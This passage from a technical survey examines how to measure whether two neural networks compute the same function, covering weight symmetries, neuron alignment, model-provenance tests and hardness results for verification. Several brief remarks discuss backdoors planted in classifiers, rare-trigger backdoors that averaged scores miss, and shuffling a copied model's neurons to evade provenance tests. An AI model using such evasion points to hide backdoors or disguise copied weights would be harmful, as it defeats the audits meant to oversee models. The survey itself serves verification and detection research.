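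Other changes preserve the outputs only on particular inputs. For example, the network ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) outputs 2 on the input (1, 1). Tripling the second neuron's incoming weight raises its contribution from 1 to 3, and changing the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to −1 brings the output back to −1 + 3 = 2. On the input (1, 2), however, these two changes raise the output from 3 to 5.

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, extend this to any number of inputs k, if the layer has more than k hidden neurons. They choose k neurons, change the others freely, and compensate by solving a system of linear equations for the chosen neurons' outgoing weights. The equations have exactly one solution if the chosen neurons' activations on the k inputs form an invertible matrix.

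They also trained a separate network to find such changes in Pythia models. For one fixed text of 16 tokens, they changed the incoming weights of one neuron in Pythia-1B and the outgoing weights of the neurons that compensate for it. The logits for that text changed about 129 times less than after a random change of similar size. Matrix similarity would give the two changed models almost the same score, because it depends on how far the weights move. The affected weights moved by only 0.069 per cent, so the result concerns only models very close to the trained one.

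Strictly, a measure of functional equivalence should not ignore symmetries of this kind, because the changed network gives different outputs on other inputs.

### Symmetries created by composition

A natural way to describe a function's fibre, meaning all the weight settings that compute it, would be to list the symmetries of each layer and combine them. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that this can miss part of the fibre. Their networks have two hidden layers and an output layer. Here is a small example, with an adjustable constant t:

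f_t(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ + t) − ReLU(x₂) − 1 − t )

For the input (3, 1), t = 0 gives ReLU(3 − 1 − 1) = 1 and t = 10 gives ReLU(13 − 1 − 11) = 1. f_t is the same function for every t ≥ −1. The outer neuron switches on only if ReLU(x₁ + t) is greater than 1 + t. Since 1 + t is never negative, ReLU(x₁ + t) is then positive, so it equals x₁ + t and the two t's cancel. Otherwise the output is 0 for every choice of t.

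Neither layer has this symmetry on its own. The first layer computes ReLU(x₁ + t) and the second subtracts 1 + t from what it receives, so both change with t. The network's output stays the same because the second layer is inactive at the point where the first neuron switches on. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe the second layer as hiding that point. This requires every neuron in the second layer to have a positive weight for the neuron whose switching point is hidden, no positive weights for the other first-layer neurons, and no positive bias.

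If the second hidden layer has only one neuron, there are also alternatives that involve no biases. For example, the function

g(x) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1 )

equals f₀ for every input. Reordering and rescaling cannot turn one network into the other, and the matrix similarity of their weights without biases is 0.55. With biases included, the networks for t = 0 and t = 10 score 0.43.

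For networks whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues worked out exactly when reordering and rescaling do not account for the whole fibre. Apart from exceptional weight settings that make up a negligible share, there are three cases:

- A neuron in the second hidden layer has only negative weights and a negative bias. It never switches on, because its inputs come from ReLU neurons and are never negative.
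- A neuron in that layer has only positive weights and a positive bias. It never switches off and therefore acts as a linear function, which can trade places with other linear functions.
- The whole layer hides one neuron of the first layer, as in the example.

Since only the signs matter, we can calculate how often a weight setting has a larger fibre if each sign is equally likely to be positive or negative. With two neurons in each hidden layer, about 47 per cent of settings do. This falls to about 1 per cent with ten neurons per layer and 0.002 per cent with twenty. Hiding accounts for only 3 percentage points of the 47, and for less than one setting in 10³² with ten neurons per layer. Training does not produce random signs, so these figures are weak evidence of how common such symmetries are in trained networks.

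Gegenfurtner and colleagues also prove that examining neighbouring layers in pairs can miss symmetries of deeper ReLU networks. They construct three consecutive ReLU layers in which reordering and rescaling neurons account for every symmetry of the first two layers together, and of the last two together, but not of all three. Examining pairs can be enough for networks built from polynomials. For ReLU networks, a comparison that corrects for each layer's known symmetries may still treat two networks as different when they compute the same function.

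### Where raw weights are informative

Symmetries cause less trouble when the networks are checkpoints from one training run, because neurons usually keep their positions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor partway through the training of a small image classifier. Matrix similarity was on average 0.15 higher for pairs of checkpoints on the same side of this change than for pairs that spanned it. Some of that gap may exist because the pairs that spanned the change were further apart in training. The score also could not show which output the backdoor affected.

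Raw weights are most useful for telling whether one model descends from another. Thakur and Khoury trained small language models with about 30 million parameters, then made descendants by training them further, deleting up to 70 per cent of the weights or storing the weights less precisely. Matrix similarity was higher between every model and its descendant than between any unrelated pair. CKA ranked a related pair above an unrelated one only 86 per cent of the time.

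The unrelated models included some that Thakur and Khoury had trained from new random weights to imitate another model's outputs. Calling these unrelated is correct when tracing a model's origin, but the same low score would mislead as a measure of how similarly two models behave.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned weight comparison into a statistical test, using the symmetry between neurons to do so. Suppose that two models started from independent random weights and that training treated all neurons alike. Then any reordering of the first model's neurons was just as likely to come out of training as the actual order, and the actual order should match the second model no better than a shuffled one. The test works as follows:

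1. Measure how close the weights of the two models are.
2. Shuffle the neurons of the first model and measure again, for example 99 times.
3. Find the rank of the original measurement among all 100.

If the original order gives the closest match, the p-value is 0.01, which means independent models would produce this result only 1 per cent of the time, whatever data they learned from. Zhu and colleagues also developed a faster version that pairs each neuron with the most similar one in the other model and counts how often the two have the same position.

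The tests covered 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. Each test gave its smallest possible p-value for all 69 related pairs, including those with a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The faster test also confirmed that Miqu, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2 70B.

Comparing outputs was less reliable. Llama 2's next-token probabilities were closer to those of the original Llama than to those of CodeLlama, even though CodeLlama descends from Llama 2 and the original Llama started from independent random weights. Earlier work found that the plain distance between weights was also unreliable, because it was sometimes larger for related models than for unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their test avoids this problem because the shuffled copies give each pair of models its own baseline.

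The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same method, but used different random starts and data orders. After 18 billion tokens, the tests still detected no relationship. That result is correct as a test of ancestry, but it means weights in matching positions can be unrelated even when two models have learned from the same text in the same way.

Weaker family relationships are also hard to detect. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of language models. Existing weight-based methods recognised pairs that shared a base model, but had difficulty distinguishing pairs from the same series, such as the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, from unrelated pairs. Chen and colleagues got better results by measuring only the overall magnitude of each weight matrix and comparing how these magnitudes vary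 from layer to layer. This method seems to detect traces of a shared training recipe. It cannot establish that two models compute similar functions, because matrices of the same magnitude can contain completely different weights.

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the models. Someone who copies a model and shuffles its neurons defeats the simple independence tests. One countermeasure is to compare quantities that shuffling does not affect. Thakur and Khoury multiply the outgoing and incoming matrices of each feed-forward layer, which cancels both reordering and rescaling:

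(W_out D⁻¹ Pᵀ)(P D W_in) = W_out W_in

They then remove a component that independently trained models tend to share and compute the cosine similarity of what remains. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.995 against the base model, and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. None of seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004.

The product also gives the right answer for the small examples above. It is (1, 1) for every version of ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), while A and B give (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. But the product leaves out the ReLU between the two matrices, so for the absolute-value network it is 1 · 1 + 1 · (−1) = 0, the same as for a network that always returns 0. A score can therefore ignore the right symmetries and still fail to distinguish two different functions.

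Zhu and colleagues dealt with tampering differently, by devising a second test that matches up the two models' neurons before comparing them. The test still identified a descendant of Llama 2 after they retrained any one of its feed-forward layers from scratch.

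## Can the weights be aligned before they are compared?

Matrix similarity compares weights by position and size, both of which are partly arbitrary. One repair is to undo the arbitrary choices first. Let A and B be the weights of two networks, and G a set of changes that leave a network's function the same. The aim is to find the change g that brings B closest to A:

d(A, B) = min ‖A − g(B)‖², over all g in G

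A distance of zero proves that the networks are functionally equivalent, because g(B) computes the same function as B and has the same weights as A. The proof needs no test data. If the distance is above zero, the networks may compute different functions, G may lack the change that relates them, or the search may have missed that change.

### Matching the neurons of one layer

Suppose that A and B each have two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. We can write each neuron as its two incoming weights followed by its outgoing weight:

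A: a₁ = (3, 0, 1), a₂ = (2, 2, 1), a₃ = (0, 1, −1)

B: b₁ = (0, 2, −1), b₂ = (3, 1, 1), b₃ = (1, 2, 1)

In this order, the squared distance between the networks is 25 and their matrix similarity is 0.42. Reordering B's neurons does not change the length of its list of weights, so the order with the smallest distance is also the one with the largest dot product. Each pair of neurons contributes its own dot product to the total:

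| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | −1 | 10 | 4 |
| a₂ | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| a₃ | 3 | 0 | 1 |

We need one entry from each row and column, with the largest possible sum. Both a₁ and a₂ score highest with b₂, but only one can be paired with it. Pairing b₂ with a₁ allows a total of 10 + 7 + 3 = 20, while pairing it with a₂ allows at most 4 + 9 + 3 = 16. The best order is therefore b₂, b₃, b₁, which reduces the squared distance to 3 and raises the similarity to 0.93.

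Three neurons have only six possible orders. For wide layers, the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing of neurons without trying every order. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

Rescaling is more awkward because it changes the norm of the weight vector. For example, one network might compute ReLU(x) with weights 1 and 1, and another 4·ReLU(x) with weights 1 and 4. If we rescale only the second network, the smallest squared distance between them is 2, reached at weights 2 and 2. If we rescale only the first, the smallest is about 0.56. The distance depends on which network we rescale, unless we first bring all neurons to a standard scale.

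### Several layers at once

The weights between two hidden layers depend on the order of the neurons in both, so we can't find the best order for each layer separately. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that finding the best orders for all the layers together is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always finds them. The usual approximation is to find the best order for one layer while keeping the others fixed, move on to the next layer, and repeat until nothing improves.

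This procedure can stop too early. Suppose A has one input, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, and one output. The first layer has incoming weights 1 and 4. Each of its neurons feeds only the corresponding neuron in the second layer, with weight 3, and the second layer has outgoing weights 1 and 4. B is A with the two neurons in each hidden layer swapped, so its incoming and outgoing weights are 4 and 1, and the weights between the hidden layers are unchanged. Both networks return 51x for positive x and 0 otherwise.

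Two copies of a network that differ only in the order of the neurons in two layers can have a matrix similarity of 34/52 ≈ 0.65. Swapping the neurons of either layer alone lowers it to 25/52 ≈ 0.48, but swapping both raises it to 1. A search that changes one layer at a time therefore stops immediately and gives the two copies a score of 0.65.

### From reordering to rotation

Much of the work on alignment aims to merge networks by averaging their weights. An influential early example, *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022), introduced three algorithms for reordering one network's neurons to match another's. It argued that, after reordering, separately trained networks often lie in nearly the same basin, a region of weight settings with low loss.

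The test is to move in a straight line from one network to the other and measure the loss along the way:

barrier = max over λ of [ L(λA + (1 − λ)g(B)) − λL(A) − (1 − λ)L(B) ]

Here L is the average loss on a dataset and λ runs from 0 to 1. Two networks with similar loss are linearly mode connected if the barrier between them is about zero. Ainsworth and colleagues achieved such a barrier between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. But they also gave a counterexample to the idea that there is always a single basin.

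Reordering neurons doesn't remove every difference between networks from different training runs. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues stitched image classifiers together using maps that could only reorder and rescale neurons. At most layers, accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points, but unrestricted linear maps did clearly better.

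Transformers also allow rotations. For each attention head, Zhang and colleagues look for the rotation R that minimises

‖R W_Q − W_Q′‖² + ‖R W_K − W_K′‖²

where the primes mark the other network's matrices. The same R must apply to queries and keys so that their products stay the same. Unlike the best order for several layers, the best rotation has an exact solution that a standard matrix decomposition provides directly. A second rotation aligns the values and outputs.

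Zhang and colleagues measured how far apart the aligned networks were and how well their average performed, but not the loss along the line between them. Rotation brought two vision transformers closer together than reordering did, but the accuracy of their plain average on CIFAR-10 rose only from 7.6 to 10.2 per cent, about what guessing would give. For language models fine-tuned to find names in text, the average score rose from 27.5 to 31.3 with DeBERTa and stayed at 60.9 with RoBERTa.

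Theus and colleagues also rotated the residual stream, which connects all the layers, and did measure the barrier. They compared three ways of finding the alignment. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same data, and weight matching uses only the weights. Learned matching starts from the alignment found by weight matching and adjusts it by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks near the middle of the line. The table gives the barriers for small six-layer transformers trained from different random starts.

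| Alignment | Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2-style language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

A barrier of 0.41 is much lower than 4.35 but not negligible, because at the worst point on the line the probability of the correct next token is typically about a third lower than expected from the two ends. Theus and colleagues tested only one pair of language models, both far smaller than current ones.

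The best results also depended on task data and a good starting point. Learned matching removed the barrier between the vision transformers after one or two passes through the data when it started from weight matching, but a barrier remained even after 15 passes when it did not. Activation matching also needs data, and it has no basis for pairing a neuron that never fires on the chosen inputs.

### What a low-loss path can show

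The barrier is an average over data, so it also misses mechanisms that the data do not trigger. The absolute-value network and the impostor that returns x differ only in a weight that has no effect on positive inputs. If the data contain only positive numbers, every network on the line between them returns x, so the barrier is zero.

Even a test on every possible input would not show that two networks share a mechanism. Consider networks of the form

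y = s·x + a·ReLU(x) + b·ReLU(−x)

With (s, a, b) = (0, 1, 1), the network computes the absolute value using one neuron for each sign. With (1, 0, 2), it passes x along and adds −2x when x is negative. The points on the line between them are (t, 1 − t, 1 + t), with t from 0 to 1. For positive x, the output is tx + (1 − t)x = x. For negative x, it is tx − (1 + t)x = −x. Every network on the line computes the absolute value exactly, although the networks at its two ends use different steps.

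A high barrier doesn't show that the mechanisms differ either, because a better alignment may exist. For the vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier ranged from 1.69 to 0.00 depending only on the alignment.

Stitching with a map trained on the task can make dissimilar layers work together. Learned matching avoids this problem when it uses only reordering and rotation, which don't change the function B computes. Theus and colleagues found that "soft" reorderings, which blend several neurons into one, often improve the network in the middle of the line, but the aligned B generally no longer computes quite the same function as the original.

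### Choosing one representative

Instead of searching for the best alignment of each pair, one can convert every network to a canonical form, which is a single chosen representative of all the weight settings that known symmetries connect. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, give a simple version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer:

1. Divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by their combined length, and multiply its outgoing weight by the same number.
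2. Sort the neurons by the resulting numbers, comparing the first number, then the second if the first is tied, and so on.

For example, a network that computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) can have the weights (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and its swapped and rescaled copy has (0, 10, 10, 0, 0.1, 0.1). Alignment turns both into (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1), so their cosine similarity rises from 0.007 to 1.

However, a tiny change in the weights can change the order. Suppose a network has two neurons with incoming weights (0.600, 0.800) and (0.601, −0.799). Sorting puts them in that order. If a little more training changes the first neuron's weights to (0.602, 0.798), it moves to second place. The cosine between the old and new lists of incoming weights is then about −0.28, although no weight changed by more than 0.002. This is especially likely in wide layers because they contain many neurons with similar values.

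Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, proposes a score called LayerDistance to avoid this instability. It describes each neuron by the inputs that activate it, which change only gradually as its weights change. The first step is to rescale the neurons to a standard length. The next is to record which of a set of sample inputs activate each neuron, and to compare neurons from the two networks using the Jaccard distance:

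distance = 1 − (inputs that activate both) / (inputs that activate at least one)

If one neuron fires on inputs 1, 2 and 3 and another on 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four inputs, so the distance between them is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the lowest total distance, and LayerDistance is the average distance over the pairs.

Kutomanov trained two networks with 32 hidden neurons to tell whether a point lies inside an ellipse. Both were about 99 per cent accurate, and their LayerDistance was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kutomanov reads this as fairly high similarity, but did not compare it with the distance for an unrelated or untrained pair, and even random neurons would overlap somewhat after the best pairing. The 0.17 is also an average over neuron pairs whose individual distances varied widely, from 0.004 to 0.83.

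As Kutomanov acknowledges, LayerDistance makes the comparison depend on data again. It discards neurons that never fire on the sample, so it would ignore the extra neuron ReLU(x − 1000) unless the sample included an input above 1000. It also ignores outgoing weights, so the impostor would have a distance of 0 from the absolute-value network on any sample.

### Comparing what the symmetries leave unchanged

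Another way to avoid a search is to compare quantities that the symmetries do not change, such as the matrix product that Thakur and Khoury used for feed-forward layers. For an attention head, the products W_Qᵀ W_K and W_O W_V stay the same under any change of basis inside the head.

For example, a head whose queries and keys are single numbers might have query weights (2, 0) and key weights (0, 3). The product W_Qᵀ W_K then has a single nonzero entry, 2 · 3 = 6. A second head with query weights (6, 0) and key weights (0, 1) has the same product. The cosine similarity of the two heads' raw weights is only 0.68, but that of their products is 1. Rotation alone could not align these heads because it does not change the size of the weights.

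Theus and colleagues therefore use the two products to compare heads, and search only for the order of the heads and the rotation of the residual stream, the two symmetries that the products don't remove. The products describe a head completely only if nothing comes between the matrices. Models such as Llama rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, so two heads with the same W_Qᵀ W_K can attend differently.

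### Checking whether the repair worked

A method meant to ignore symmetries can be tested by changing a network's weights without changing its function and checking that the method's output stays the same. Cha and colleagues did this in November 2026 for "weight readers", models that take another network's weights as input and predict something about that network. The input networks were neural fields, each of which encodes one image by mapping coordinates to brightness or colour, and the readers' task was to predict what the image showed.

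One reader used summary statistics of the weights to distinguish six shapes. It was right for 96.7 per cent of the original networks, but for only 24.2 per cent after the researchers reordered and rescaled the neurons. The accuracy of another reader, designed to ignore the order of the neurons, fell from 96.7 to 20 per cent because it still depended on their scale. When the researchers normalised the scale before training and testing the readers, their accuracy was 97.5 and 95 per cent respectively, and reordering and rescaling the neurons no longer affected it.

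Accuracy alone can hide such a dependence. Cha and colleagues also tested HiddenProbe, a published reader, on 10,000 neural fields that use sine functions. Shifting a neuron's bias by a whole period of the sine leaves the image unchanged. One such shift changed 7.3 per cent of the reader's predictions, but accuracy fell only from 57.8 to 57.6 per cent because the new errors and new correct answers nearly cancelled out. Three-period shifts changed 22 per cent of predictions and lowered accuracy to 54.4 per cent.

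A method can pass this kind of audit without being useful, since a reader that always gives the same answer would pass. A less trivial example is a reader of handwritten digits that got only 38.7 per cent right from a canonical form containing all the information needed to reconstruct the image. Accuracy rose to 81.5 per cent when the researchers used that information to compute the network's outputs before classifying the digits. To be useful, a similarity score should also fall when the function changes.

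An audit can only include known symmetries. Normalising and sorting neurons would not make the weights of f₀ and f₁₀ from the previous section identical, because the symmetry between these networks involves two layers at once. An audit could include that symmetry too, but deeper ReLU networks can have others that nobody has listed.

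## What should a good similarity criterion satisfy?

A similarity measure can pass every check for known symmetries and still depend on the choice of test data, take too long to compute or be sensitive to the wrong changes. Choosing between measures therefore requires a list of what a good one should do, though some of these requirements conflict.

### Three criteria

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose dataset independence, symmetry invariance and tractable scalability.

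Dataset independence means that the score depends on the two networks, not on a sample of inputs. This matters because some claims, such as that fine-tuning has not added a backdoor, are about all inputs, and no sample can establish them.

Symmetry invariance means that the score stays the same when the weights change but the function doesn't. The score should be unaffected by reordering and rescaling, and also by whether a mechanism uses one neuron or many, or one layer or several. Otherwise two training runs that arrive at the same function could look unrelated.

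Tractable scalability means the score is efficient to compute for large networks. This excludes methods whose compute grows exponentially, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also want to avoid sampling, because the error of an average over n random inputs shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If 10,000 inputs give an error of 0.01, an error of 0.001 takes a million. They want to compute the score quickly enough to use it as a training target, for example to make a simplified substitute as similar as possible to the original.

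The case against sampling is the weakest of these arguments. The error of a sample average depends on how much the outputs vary, not on the number of weights, and ordinary training already works with noisy estimates from small batches of data. A more serious problem is that a sample can miss the one input that matters, but that is already a reason to require dataset independence.

### What else a score needs

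The score should fall gradually as the functions of the two networks diverge. A score of 1 for equivalent networks and 0 for all others could satisfy the first two criteria, but it would be of little use because real pairs of networks are hardly ever equivalent. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, point out that pruning, which deletes parts of a network to make it smaller, invariably changes its behaviour, and someone who has pruned a network needs to know by how much. A score that falls gradually as the weights diverge is not enough, because rescaling a neuron can change its weights a lot without changing the function.

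It also helps if the score shows where two networks differ. Suppose a classifier has ten outputs of equal average size, and fine-tuning reverses the sign of one and leaves the other nine alone. The cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned outputs is then (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. It could also be 0.8 if all ten outputs had changed moderately. A separate score for each output distinguishes the two cases, although it doesn't show which neurons or layers are responsible.

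A score should also be sensitive to the changes that matter, as Ding and colleagues argued when they tested CKA. Which changes matter depends on the purpose. If a classifier's logits for two labels move from 1.00 and 0.99 to 0.99 and 1.00, each changes by only 0.01, but the predicted label changes. Multiplying both logits by 100 changes the outputs much more and leaves the label the same. Teuber and colleagues found pairs of networks whose outputs stayed within a small tolerance of each other throughout a region of inputs, but whose labels sometimes differed there.

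Finally, whoever reports a score should state its level of description, meaning which differences it ignores. Two attention heads could match in some of the five respects that Trott listed but not in others, for example by having the same effect but sitting in different layers. No calculation can settle whether they are the same, because that depends on which respects count. Someone checking whether a finding carries over to another training run can ignore the numbering of the heads, but switching off a component in one particular network requires knowing its exact location.

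### The danger of ignoring too much

Matrix similarity ignores too few differences, but a measure can also ignore so many that it counts almost any two things as a match. Stitching with a map trained on the task came close to doing this, since it could connect layers that perform very different computations.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) examine an extreme case in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They consider a test like the one Méloux and colleagues used, in which swapping in values from another input should change the output as the algorithm predicts. In this version, a map first translates the network's activations into the algorithm's intermediate results, and researchers swap the translated values. Most studies use linear maps, but the test's definition also allows non-linear ones.

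Sutter and colleagues proved that if any map between a network and an algorithm is allowed, almost any network matches any algorithm that gives the same answers. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that suitable activations in each layer could produce every possible output. It also assumes that the network has enough different activations to represent the algorithm's intermediate results.

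Sun and Toneva's list-checking task shows why this is possible. Suppose a network checks a list by counting, and its activations in some layer are different for every list. A sufficiently powerful map can recover the list from the activations and then sort it. The sorted list now appears to be in the activations, although the map did the sorting. Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights. These models cannot do the task with John, Mary and the drink, but the maps still reached a perfect score on the test for the task's algorithm.

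Allowing only linear maps prevents most of this, but it assumes that networks store information in a linear form, and a linear map will miss anything stored another way. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how powerful the map should be. Congruity relies on linear maps, so it makes the same assumption.

### Where the requirements conflict

Dataset independence conflicts with the wish for a gradual score. To say how different two functions are on average, one has to decide how much each input counts. Take the absolute-value network and the impostor that returns x, and draw the inputs from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1:

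| Mean of the inputs | Cosine of the two networks' outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.998 |

The networks are the same in each row, but the score ranges from "unrelated" to "almost identical". As long as every region of inputs has some probability, the choice of distribution affects every score between continuous functions except a score of exactly 1.

"Dataset independent" can therefore only mean that the weighting of inputs is fixed in advance. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a Gaussian distribution with mean 0, which lets them calculate the average from the weights of a multilinear model. This removes the need to collect data and makes scores comparable between studies. But for an image classifier, the distribution places nearly all of its probability on inputs that look like television static.

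Taking the largest difference instead of the average avoids weighting the inputs, but it requires choosing a region of inputs. The absolute-value network with the extra neuron ReLU(x − 1000) differs from the original by x − 1000 for every x above 1000. The largest difference is 0 if the region ends at 1000, 9000 if it ends at 10,000, and infinite if it has no upper limit.

A gradual score can also miss differences that matter. A backdoor with a rare trigger changes a network's behaviour only slightly on average, but may be very important in practice. Fixing the weighting in advance doesn't solve this. A mechanism that needs a hundred particular inputs to all exceed 1 has almost no weight under a Gaussian distribution. An exact average would include it, but a computer that stores about 16 significant digits would still round the score to 1 unless the outputs there were enormous.

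Symmetry invariance conflicts with the aim of comparing mechanisms. A score that ignores every function-preserving change cannot distinguish the two ways of computing an absolute value. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues accept this because they define equivalence by function. Their criterion is therefore suitable for testing whether fine-tuning changed what a model does, but not whether two models reach the same answers by different steps.

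One way around this is to compare the functions of parts. If we check whether corresponding layers of two networks compute the same function, we can learn something about the networks' steps. But the result depends on where we draw the boundaries, and the score will change if a mechanism moves from one layer to the next. The criterion of symmetry invariance was meant to prevent such changes.

### How hard is exact equivalence?

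Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues think that no measure can efficiently meet all three of their criteria for ordinary networks. They give no proof, but results from complexity theory support their view. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) determined how the difficulty of deciding whether two ReLU networks compute the same function depends on the number of hidden layers.

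With one hidden layer, the problem is in P, meaning an algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the networks' size. The algorithm subtracts one network from the other, which gives a single network with the neurons of both, and checks whether this network always returns 0. Its function can bend only where a neuron switches on or off, so the algorithm groups the neurons that switch at the same place and adds up how much each one bends the function. If every total is zero, the function has no bends and is therefore linear, so evaluating it at a few points shows whether it is zero everywhere.

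For the absolute-value network and its version with the extra neuron, the difference is −ReLU(x − 1000). The only bend left after cancellation is at x = 1000, so the networks are different. The algorithm finds this from the weights, without guessing that inputs above 1000 matter.

With two hidden layers, or any larger fixed number, the problem is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if a computer can quickly check evidence for a "no" answer, which here is an input on which the networks disagree. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP, so an algorithm that solved it quickly in all cases would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

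The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In the satisfiability problem, one has to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues treat 1 as true and 0 as false, and build a network that computes

f(x) = ReLU( 1/(n + 1) − D(x) − C₁(x) − C₂(x) − … )

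D(x) adds up how far each input is from the nearer of 0 and 1. Each clause has its own penalty C, which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For "x₁ or x₂" the penalty is ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and for "not x₁" it is ReLU(x₁). The first hidden layer computes all these terms, and the second consists of the outer ReLU. For the two example clauses, n is 2 and the results are:

| Input (x₁, x₂) | D | Penalty for "x₁ or x₂" | Penalty for "not x₁" | Output |
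|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | ½ | 0 |

The output is positive at (0, 1) because this choice satisfies both clauses. D is necessary because the network accepts all real numbers, not just 0 and 1. For example, no choice of true and false satisfies all four clauses "x₁ or x₂", "x₁ or not x₂", "not x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂", but all four penalties are 0 at (½, ½), so the output there would be positive without D.

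If no choice satisfies the clauses, f is 0 for every input. Deciding whether this network is equivalent to one that always returns 0 therefore solves the puzzle. This works even when the network is ordinary and small. Its weights are all 0, ±1 or ±2, and with n variables and m clauses it has 4n + m neurons in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

Suppose a similarity score equals 1 if and only if two networks compute the same function, up to a positive factor, and a computer can calculate the score exactly in polynomial time. That score would decide equivalence in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no such score exists for all ReLU networks with two hidden layers.

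### Ways around the hardness

Restricting the networks can make the problem easier. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide equivalence for networks with two hidden layers if the first is no wider than the input and the weights are generic. Generic weights exclude exact coincidences, such as two neurons cancelling each other. The algorithm uses their complete description of the weight settings that compute the same function. This is consistent with the hardness result, because the puzzle network has n inputs and more than 4n neurons in its first hidden layer. The width restriction excludes many practical networks, including the feed-forward layers of most language models, which are wider than their inputs.

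Having few inputs helps less. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output. One method is to check every region in which the network is linear. The number of regions can grow like n^(kd) for k hidden layers of n neurons and d inputs, so two layers of 100 neurons and ten inputs could give around 10⁴⁰ regions. Froese and colleagues show that no method can do much better in general if a widely used conjecture about satisfiability is true. The result also applies to checking equivalence, because a network f never gives a positive output exactly when ReLU(f) is equivalent to a network that always outputs 0.

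Allowing a small tolerance does not remove the difficulty either. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) proves that it is coNP-complete to decide whether two networks' outputs stay within a given tolerance of each other on every input in a region. The 2024 paper by Teuber and colleagues proves that it is also coNP-complete to decide whether two networks always choose the same label.

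These results all concern the worst input. Averages are easier to estimate, but they reveal very little about the puzzle network. If there are 100 variables and only one choice of values satisfies the clauses, a random Gaussian input has less than a 10⁻¹⁷⁰ chance of producing a positive output, so adding this network to another would leave any average score practically unchanged. Approximating an average can take little compute because it doesn't require finding the difference that makes exact equivalence hard to check.

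Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, found a kind of approximation that uses the weights. Their networks take only 0s and 1s as inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Deciding whether such a network always answers "no" is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. But a computer can quickly distinguish networks that always answer "no" from networks that are far from doing so. A network is "far" if no change to a given fraction of the weights in each layer would make it answer "no" on almost all inputs.

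The test picks inputs and hidden neurons at random and examines the small network they form. The number of weights it reads depends on the chosen fraction and the acceptable error rate, but not on the size of the network. Czumaj and Sohler also construct networks that this test identifies as far from always answering "no", although finding a single "yes" by trying random inputs would take exponentially many tries.

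Their test uses a weighting fixed in advance, with all inputs equally likely. If the inputs instead come from an unknown distribution, every test must read a number of weights and input values that grows almost in proportion to the number of inputs. This is a computational argument for fixing the weighting. However, the test would not reliably detect backdoors. Changing a small fraction of the weights can remove a backdoor that uses only a few neurons, so a network with such a backdoor may not count as far from a clean one.

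Worst-case hardness also rules out only an algorithm that is fast for every pair of networks. A typical pair of trained networks may still be easy to compare, especially if the two differ on common inputs. Hardness matters more when someone may have built a network to hide a difference, since an attacker can choose a hard case. The result applies to ReLU networks, so other kinds of network may still allow an efficient exact comparison.

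### What formal verification can prove

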